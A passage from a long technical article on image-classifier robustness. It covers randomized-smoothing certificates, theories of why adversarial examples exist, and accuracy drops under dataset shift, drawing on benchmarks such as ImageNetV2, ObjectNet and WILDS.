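Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. If p_A is at least 0.9, the other classes together have probability at most 0.1, and Φ⁻¹ of these two bounds is 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst f that still labels 90% of the noisy copies A. The copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who adds δ moves the whole cloud. The attack does the most damage if f's errors all lie on the side the cloud moves towards, so the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the image's side. For 90% of the original cloud to lie on that side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the image. Moving the cloud by 0.3, or 0.6σ, leaves at least 75% of it on the A side. The share falls to one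 half only when the shift reaches 1.28σ, or 0.64, so any smaller shift leaves A in the majority.

These probabilities alone cannot certify a radius larger than R, because a classifier with the flat boundary is consistent with them and fails just beyond R. Real networks may be more robust than this worst case. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap between certified and tested accuracy to the fact that the theorem does not use the base classifier's Lipschitz continuity.

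A computer can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound by sampling. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. If all n samples give class A, the bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 samples, that is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, even if f returns A everywhere. A million samples would raise it only to about 4.35σ.

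Raising σ allows a larger radius but destroys detail in the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images to limit this loss of accuracy. More recent methods first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. The theorem still holds, because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as f. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model misjudges the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that most confused the classifier and trained the classifier on the resulting images. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 59% to 64%, compared with 37% for Cohen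 and colleagues in 2019.

### Certified accuracy beside tested accuracy

The table gives some of the strongest certified results of 2025 and 2026, along with the record for adversarial training and an earlier specialised Lipschitz network, SortNet. The tested column gives the same network's accuracy under AutoAttack, where the papers report it.

| Data and budget | Network | Clean | Certified | Tested |
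|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | – | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues (smoothing) | 75.2% | 62.8% | – |
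| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Hedayatnia and colleagues (smoothing) | 79% | 64% | – |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 33 percentage points below the best accuracy measured under attack. ImageNet has no such direct comparison, because RobustBench tests it at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, that budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 6.1, far larger than any radius in the table.

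Smoothing scores well above Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, but its 64% was measured on only 100 images, so the margin of error is more than nine points either way. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used 500 images and an older network. A smoothing method from 2019 still slightly beat theirs at a radius of 0.5, with 63.4%, and theirs did better only at larger radii.

### What the proofs leave out

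Smoothing suits the ℓ2 norm but gives weak ℓ∞ guarantees for images with many pixels. Changing each of d values by ε produces a perturbation with ℓ2 norm ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. On a standard ImageNet image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers changes of about two-thirds of one brightness step per value. Covering changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. If p_A is 0.9, that radius requires noise with σ = 1.36, which is larger than the entire brightness range. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. This may keep the ℓ∞ guarantee from shrinking as resolution rises, but the guarantee would still be small.

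Certification by smoothing is also slow. In 2019 it took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the classifier decline by pushing the vote towards a tie, even inside the certified radius.

Hu and colleagues argue that the 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security requires an absolute guarantee. But reducing that chance to one in a million would lower the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ. The amount of computation smoothing requires seems a more serious objection.

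Every certificate covers only the stated set of changes to the input. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, the network's accuracy was 21.0%. No comparable proof exists for the safety of language models, partly because users can type anything and nobody has defined a small set of changes that covers what attackers do.

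Defenders of certification reply that the result is final inside the stated set. No attack within the same budget can lower the 35.8% that Melis and colleagues certified unless the proof or the software that produced it contains an error.

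## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Adversarial training and certified training both work up to a point, but nobody has settled why ordinary networks are so easy to fool. Researchers have offered explanations since 2014 without reaching a consensus, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A good explanation also has to account for why the same perturbation often fools networks that were trained separately yet hardly affects people.

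### Local linearity

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause was instead the networks' nearly linear behaviour, which their one-step attack exploits.

Some of Goodfellow and colleagues' best evidence came from testing whether adversarial examples transfer between models. They computed adversarial digits on a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has stored. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the RBF network were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time. The deep network's mistakes therefore looked a lot like a linear classifier's. Goodfellow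 and colleagues also attacked an ensemble of twelve networks and got a 91.1% error rate, which is hard to explain if each network has its own weaknesses.

PGD, which takes many small steps, is much stronger than the one-step attack, but the two should work about equally well if networks were close to linear. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see. In 2016 Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin suggested that overfitting tilts the boundary between classes until it lies very close to the data, along directions where natural images hardly vary.

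### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of explanations attributes adversarial examples to the number of input dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Luke Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A network could classify millions of random points without a mistake, and an attack would still find misclassified points close to correctly classified ones.

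They proved that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere has this problem. In n dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, within a few multiples of 1/√n. Suppose the classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps the errors furthest from everything else is a single cap around one pole, and even then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is only about

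$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

For n = 500 and an error rate of one in a thousand, this is 0.14, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. With an error rate of one in a million, this rises only to 0.21.

Photographs do not lie on a sphere, but Ali Shafahi, Ronny Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved similar results for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, provided that the images of a class are not too concentrated. Let U be the highest density of the class relative to uniform noise. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of all possible images, the share of the class's images that are safe from every ℓ2 change of size ε is at most about U(1 − Φ(ε√(2π))). For uniform noise, U is 1, and at ε = 2 fewer than one image in a million is safe.

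The bound depends heavily on U. If the images of a class were spread evenly over half the brightness range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, U would be about 10^925. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random noise. Real photographs are far more concentrated than that. Shafahi and colleagues found that classifiers of MNIST digits enlarged to roughly the dimension of CIFAR-10 were much harder to fool than CIFAR-10 classifiers, so dimension can't be the only factor. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), however, reports empirical evidence that higher input dimension makes attacks easier, and extends the geometric argument to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class.

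The usual objection is that the theorems apply to any way of assigning images to classes, including a person's. People recognise most photographs after a change of 8/255, so either photographs violate the theorems' assumptions or people misclassify nearby images that nobody has found. It seems much more likely that photographs violate the assumptions, given how concentrated they are. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, so geometric limits cannot fully explain adversarial examples on those datasets.

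### Errors under random noise

Nicolas Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connected adversarial examples to the errors networks make on images with random noise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the copies of an ImageNet photograph made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to every pixel value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, it lies 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the photograph. The noise moves a standard photograph of 150,528 values by about 39. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change about 170 times smaller than the noise.

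Whatever the shape of the boundary, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of real image classifiers were roughly where a flat boundary would put them. On this view, small adversarial perturbations need no special explanation, because one should expect them of a network that makes a moderate number of mistakes under noise.

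Ilyas and colleagues object that this only moves the question, because it leaves open why networks make those mistakes under noise.

### Features, not bugs

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the vulnerability comes from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives an attack:

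$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature is non-robust if it helps predict the label but an attacker can erase or reverse it with a small change to the input. One example might be a faint texture common in photographs of cats. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, so the network will use non-robust features too. Networks trained on similar data will learn similar features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

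They tested this by changing only the training images. For the first experiment, they used three steps to build a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only the features an adversarially trained network uses.

1. Take a training image x and record the activations of the robust network's last layer before the class scores.
2. Start from a different training image, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps until it produces nearly the same activations.
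3. Give the result the label of x.

Features that the robust network ignores come from the random starting image, so they no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images without adversarial attacks. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. All accuracies below are on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

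| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ordinary network to push each training image towards another class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and relabelled the image as that class. In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every cat image was labelled "deer" but still looked like a cat. To a person, the whole dataset would look mislabelled.

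A new network trained on the randomly relabelled images reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test images. With the fixed relabelling, accuracy was 43.7%. The network trained on the fixed relabelling must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, because one that had learned to call anything that looks like a cat a deer would have scored about zero. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the two accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. These results count against overfitting as the explanation, because accidental quirks of one network's training set would not help another network classify new photographs.

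In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He found that this leakage could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the randomly relabelled version. Leakage does not explain the fixed relabelling well, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh's second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), examined what kinds of features meet the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one can meet it, but argue that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on the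 test images.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. Training on them did not produce a good classifier, so they contained nothing useful about the classes. Non-robust features therefore cannot account for every adversarial example. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues argue more narrowly that an explanation must include the data, but that a given network need not learn every non-robust feature in it.

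Later work disagrees about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. It also found that ordinary training on the "robust" images gave little robustness under AutoAttack. Ilyas and colleagues had tested with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner loss, which was careful for 2019, but their first experiment now looks weaker than their second. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from attacks that exploit a particular network's blind spots.

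### Features that share neurons

A network often needs to represent more properties of its input than a layer has neurons. It can do this by giving the properties overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Suppose a network has to find which of four classes has the most evidence, but can store only two numbers. It can store the evidence for class 1 minus that for class 3, and the evidence for class 2 minus that for class 4. This works as long as inputs rarely contain evidence for both classes in a pair. For an input with evidence of 0.6 for class 1, 0.5 for class 2 and none for the others, the network stores 0.6 and 0.5 and correctly answers class 1. If an attacker adds 0.15 of evidence for class 3, the first number drops to 0.45 and the network answers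 class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. If the network could store all four numbers separately, the attacker could get that answer only by changing the input so that class 2 had the most evidence.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a task of this kind. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between directions, and the perturbations PGD found matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the training inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. Strong correlations led to nearly the same arrangement in every network, and 98% of attacks transferred.

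The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores and checked whether the overlaps in that layer predicted how an attack would affect the other classes. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with wider layers, so something other than overlap in the last layer must have contributed. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

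In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could change robustness but not superposition directly. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks. Adversarial images made with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the network's last stage. This would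 be expected if the attack exploited interference between overlapping features, but an attack that works for another reason could also activate many features.

### The set of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues looked at all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% sure that it saw, say, a cat. They measured the spread of up to a million such samples per class with the participation ratio:

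$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If three directions have variances of 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the variances are 9, 1 and 0, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues also used a second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, which gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On both measures, the network accepts a set of images much larger than the set of real photographs. If a set spreads out in nearly every direction, any photograph is likely to be close to it. In a simplified model that replaces the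 real set with an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose to 3,072.

They then tested 18 networks from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the distance from random noise to the set grew. Some samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer in the few classes where the ratio was lowest, but samples in nearly all the other classes looked like noise.

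This correlation does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, and none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce this dimension. The sampling method also makes dimension and vulnerability hard to separate. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. An easily fooled network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples remain almost pure noise and have a ratio of about 3,060. A robust network needs a larger change, which leaves less of the noise. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily the network is fooled.

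The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 describes photographs, but people would also recognise cats in drawings, negatives and very noisy images. Nobody has sampled the full set of images that a person would recognise as cats.

### Whether people are affected

Adversarial examples may also affect people. Gamaleldin Elsayed, Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations that fooled several networks at once, then showed people the perturbed images for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations made people more likely to choose the class the attack targeted. Flipping the perturbations upside down before adding them weakened the effect, so reduced image quality alone does not explain it.

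In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran, Josh Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, each pushed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two of its 255 brightness steps.

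These effects are small, and a forced choice between two pictures is a much more sensitive test than naming what a picture shows. They still suggest that human vision picks up some of what networks respond to in these perturbations, which fits the idea that the perturbations contain real features. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so attacks on people must rely on transfer from networks, and the experiments put only a lower limit on human susceptibility. Some perturbations against strongly robust networks, however, visibly change the object.

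### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts can be true together because they describe different parts of the problem. Stevinson and colleagues accept that near-linearity makes gradient attacks work, and argue that superposition determines which directions are sensitive. The noise result gives the distance to the nearest error for a given error rate, whatever causes the errors. The non-robust features and superposition accounts differ more, because Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to patterns in the data, while the superposition account holds that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mislabelled datasets worked because the perturbations activated overlapping combinations of useful features. The strong geometric claim that no classifier can be robust is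 the hardest to defend, since people are close to robust classifiers themselves.

The explanations also imply different defenses. If linearity causes adversarial examples, more nonlinear networks should resist them better. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a simple RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarially perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. The deeper RBF networks that resisted attack could not fit their training data well.

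If adversarial examples exist because models make errors under random noise, reducing those errors should help, but they have to become extremely rare. Moving a flat decision boundary from 2.33σ to 6σ away from an input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, requires cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise added, and the one-step attack still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as when they trained without noise.

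The features account predicts that training a network not to use fragile features makes it robust but less accurate. It also predicts that robust training needs more images, because each image then contains less usable information. Both predictions match the results of adversarial training, although other accounts could explain them too. The superposition account instead predicts that a robust network can represent fewer features, because its features overlap less, so larger networks should lose less accuracy.

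Salvatore and colleagues' account suggests training networks to accept a smaller set of images. If doing this without training on attacked images raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, that would be much better evidence of a cause than the correlation across 18 networks.

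## How accuracy falls on new data

Classifiers lose accuracy not only on adversarial examples, which come from a deliberate search for errors, but also on ordinary, unaltered photographs from a different collection. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested how recognizable collections are with a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections used in object recognition and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The game was easier because some collections contained mostly city scenes and others professional photographs. But a classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections still named the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The car pictures also differed between collections. For example, Caltech-101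 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six image collections and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them, was 53.4% on images from the training collection and 27.5% on images from the other five.

This drop may occur because the new images differ from the training images or because they are harder. A classifier trained to find cars in SUN09, a collection of whole scenes, scored 28.2% on SUN09 itself, while one trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9% on Caltech-101. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet did better on the other collections (33.9% on average) than on ImageNet (20.7%), because two of the others were very easy. Most later disputes about such drops concern how to separate these two causes.

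### Corrupted copies of the same images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) keeps ImageNet's validation images and changes only their quality. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Under the rules of this benchmark, ImageNet-C, developers should not train on the same corruptions.

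The score for a corruption c adds up a network's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over all 15, which is called the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, scored 76.7%.

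ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% compared with 43.5%), so its lower score doesn't by itself show that it is more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a second score that subtracts each network's clean error first. Suppose AlexNet's error rates under fog are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and ResNet-50's are 40%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%. The sums are 395 and 325, so the first score is 82%. Subtracting the clean error five times leaves 177.5 for AlexNet and 205.5 for ResNet-50, so the second score is 116%. In this example, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors in fog, but fog raises its error rate more. On the real benchmark, relative robustness hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet and may have declined slightly.

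### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Corruptions are artificial. By 2018, researchers also worried that years of choosing models by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images had made those scores unreliable. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new CIFAR-10 test images and found that accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 percentage points. They extended the experiment to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

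The new test sets were made by following the original procedures as closely as possible. The 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images came from the same larger collection as the originals. The 10,000 new ImageNet images, called ImageNetV2, came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and dated from about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, checked the labels with nearly the same instructions as before.

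| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model of 2018 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model of 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If overfitting to the old test images had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most chances to tune them. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues concede that these results do not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's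 accuracy by the same amount.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their images were slightly harder than those in the original test set. At least ten workers saw each candidate image, and the share who picked it as an example of its class is its selection frequency. The average in ImageNetV2 is 0.73. When they kept only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average rose to 0.85 and the accuracy drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. On the most frequently selected images, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. The images in all three versions were correctly labelled.

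A simple model explains why harder images would cost better classifiers less. Give each classifier a skill s, and let the difficulty of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty in the way Recht and colleagues assumed, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 2 are 76% and 92% accurate. Raising μ to 0.5 lowers these figures to 64% and 86%. The better classifier loses six points instead of twelve, although both face the same increase in difficulty.

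### How much harder the new images were

Recht and colleagues had tried to match the selection frequencies of the old images, so it was unclear why the new ones should be harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. They compare it to a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads each time, the two sets have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, the Flickr candidates included many unclear photographs, and some got high selection frequencies from ten workers by luck.

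Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder to recognise. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

People trained on the classes do not seem to find the new images harder. Vaishaal Shankar, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to use all 1,000 classes and accepted any label that correctly described something in the picture. They were equally accurate on both test sets, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' result, because a photograph that a hurried worker skips may be easy for someone who has studied the classes. The original drop of nearly 12 points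 therefore overstates what models lose on new images of equal difficulty, but models are more sensitive than trained people to small changes in how the images were chosen.

### Household objects, hospitals and camera traps

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the change much larger in *ObjectNet*. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a dining room, so a network can do well without recognising chairs from other angles. The researchers paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph objects in their homes, and randomly assigned the room, the object's orientation and the camera position. The test set has 50,000 images in 313 classes. On the 113 classes that also occur in ImageNet, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. People identified the objects about 95% of the time in a preliminary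 test.

Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. These gaps are probably too large, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. With about 40 photographs per class and room, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points between the best and worst of four rooms. Other objects in the picture also caused part of the drop. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats the test on images cropped to the object. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points over the original results, and from 27% to 70% for bananas, but overall it was still well below accuracy on ImageNet.

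*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets chosen to reflect shifts that developers meet in practice. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. Some datasets test the model on domains that were not in its training data, while others test it on domains that were and measure how well it does on the worst one.

The medical example, Camelyon17, consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals and look different mainly because the hospitals stain them differently. A network with ordinary training was 93% accurate on patches from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70% accurate on patches from a new hospital.

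The wildlife example, iWildCam, has about 200,000 photographs of 182 species from 323 automatic cameras. Each camera photographs a single scene, so a network can learn that scene's background and the animals that usually pass. Koh and colleagues measure performance with macro F1, which accounts for missed animals and false alarms for each species, then averages across species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The network scored 47 on the cameras used in training and 31 on new ones.

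Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop in accuracy, so their results do not show how often a change of hospital or camera causes such a drop. They list several datasets that they left out because accuracy barely changed, including data for object recognition in self-driving cars across different locations.

### Shortcuts

A network takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Ordinary tests do not expose shortcuts, as the example of the startup's blood test showed.

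In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ImageNet networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. Shape and texture indicate the same object in ordinary photographs, so the researchers used an algorithm to combine the outline of one image with the surface of another, making images such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 22%. The researchers then gave every ImageNet photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture can evidently learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage it.

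John Zech and colleagues (2018) found a more worrying shortcut in chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1% did. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.93 on new images from these two sources and 0.82 on images from a third.

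About nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only a fifth of the images without pneumonia did. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gave an AUC of 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. A network could easily use this difference, because another network identified the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. This makes the AUC of 0.93 a poor measure of how well the network recognised pneumonia.

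### Models that tie in testing

Removing a known shortcut does not determine which rule a network will learn, because many rules may fit the same data equally well. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification and illustrated it with a standard epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, the growth in cases depends only on the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Daily rates of 0.3 and 0.1 therefore fit the early case counts as well as rates of 0.4 and 0.2. But infections peak at 30% of the population with the first pair of rates and 15% with the second.

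D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet but about 2.4 points on strongly pixelated images. Choosing a network by its ImageNet score would therefore have meant choosing its behaviour on pixelated images almost at random. On ObjectNet, however, the standard deviation was only about 0.2 points, so models with similar test scores do not always differ much on new data.

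### Accuracy on the line

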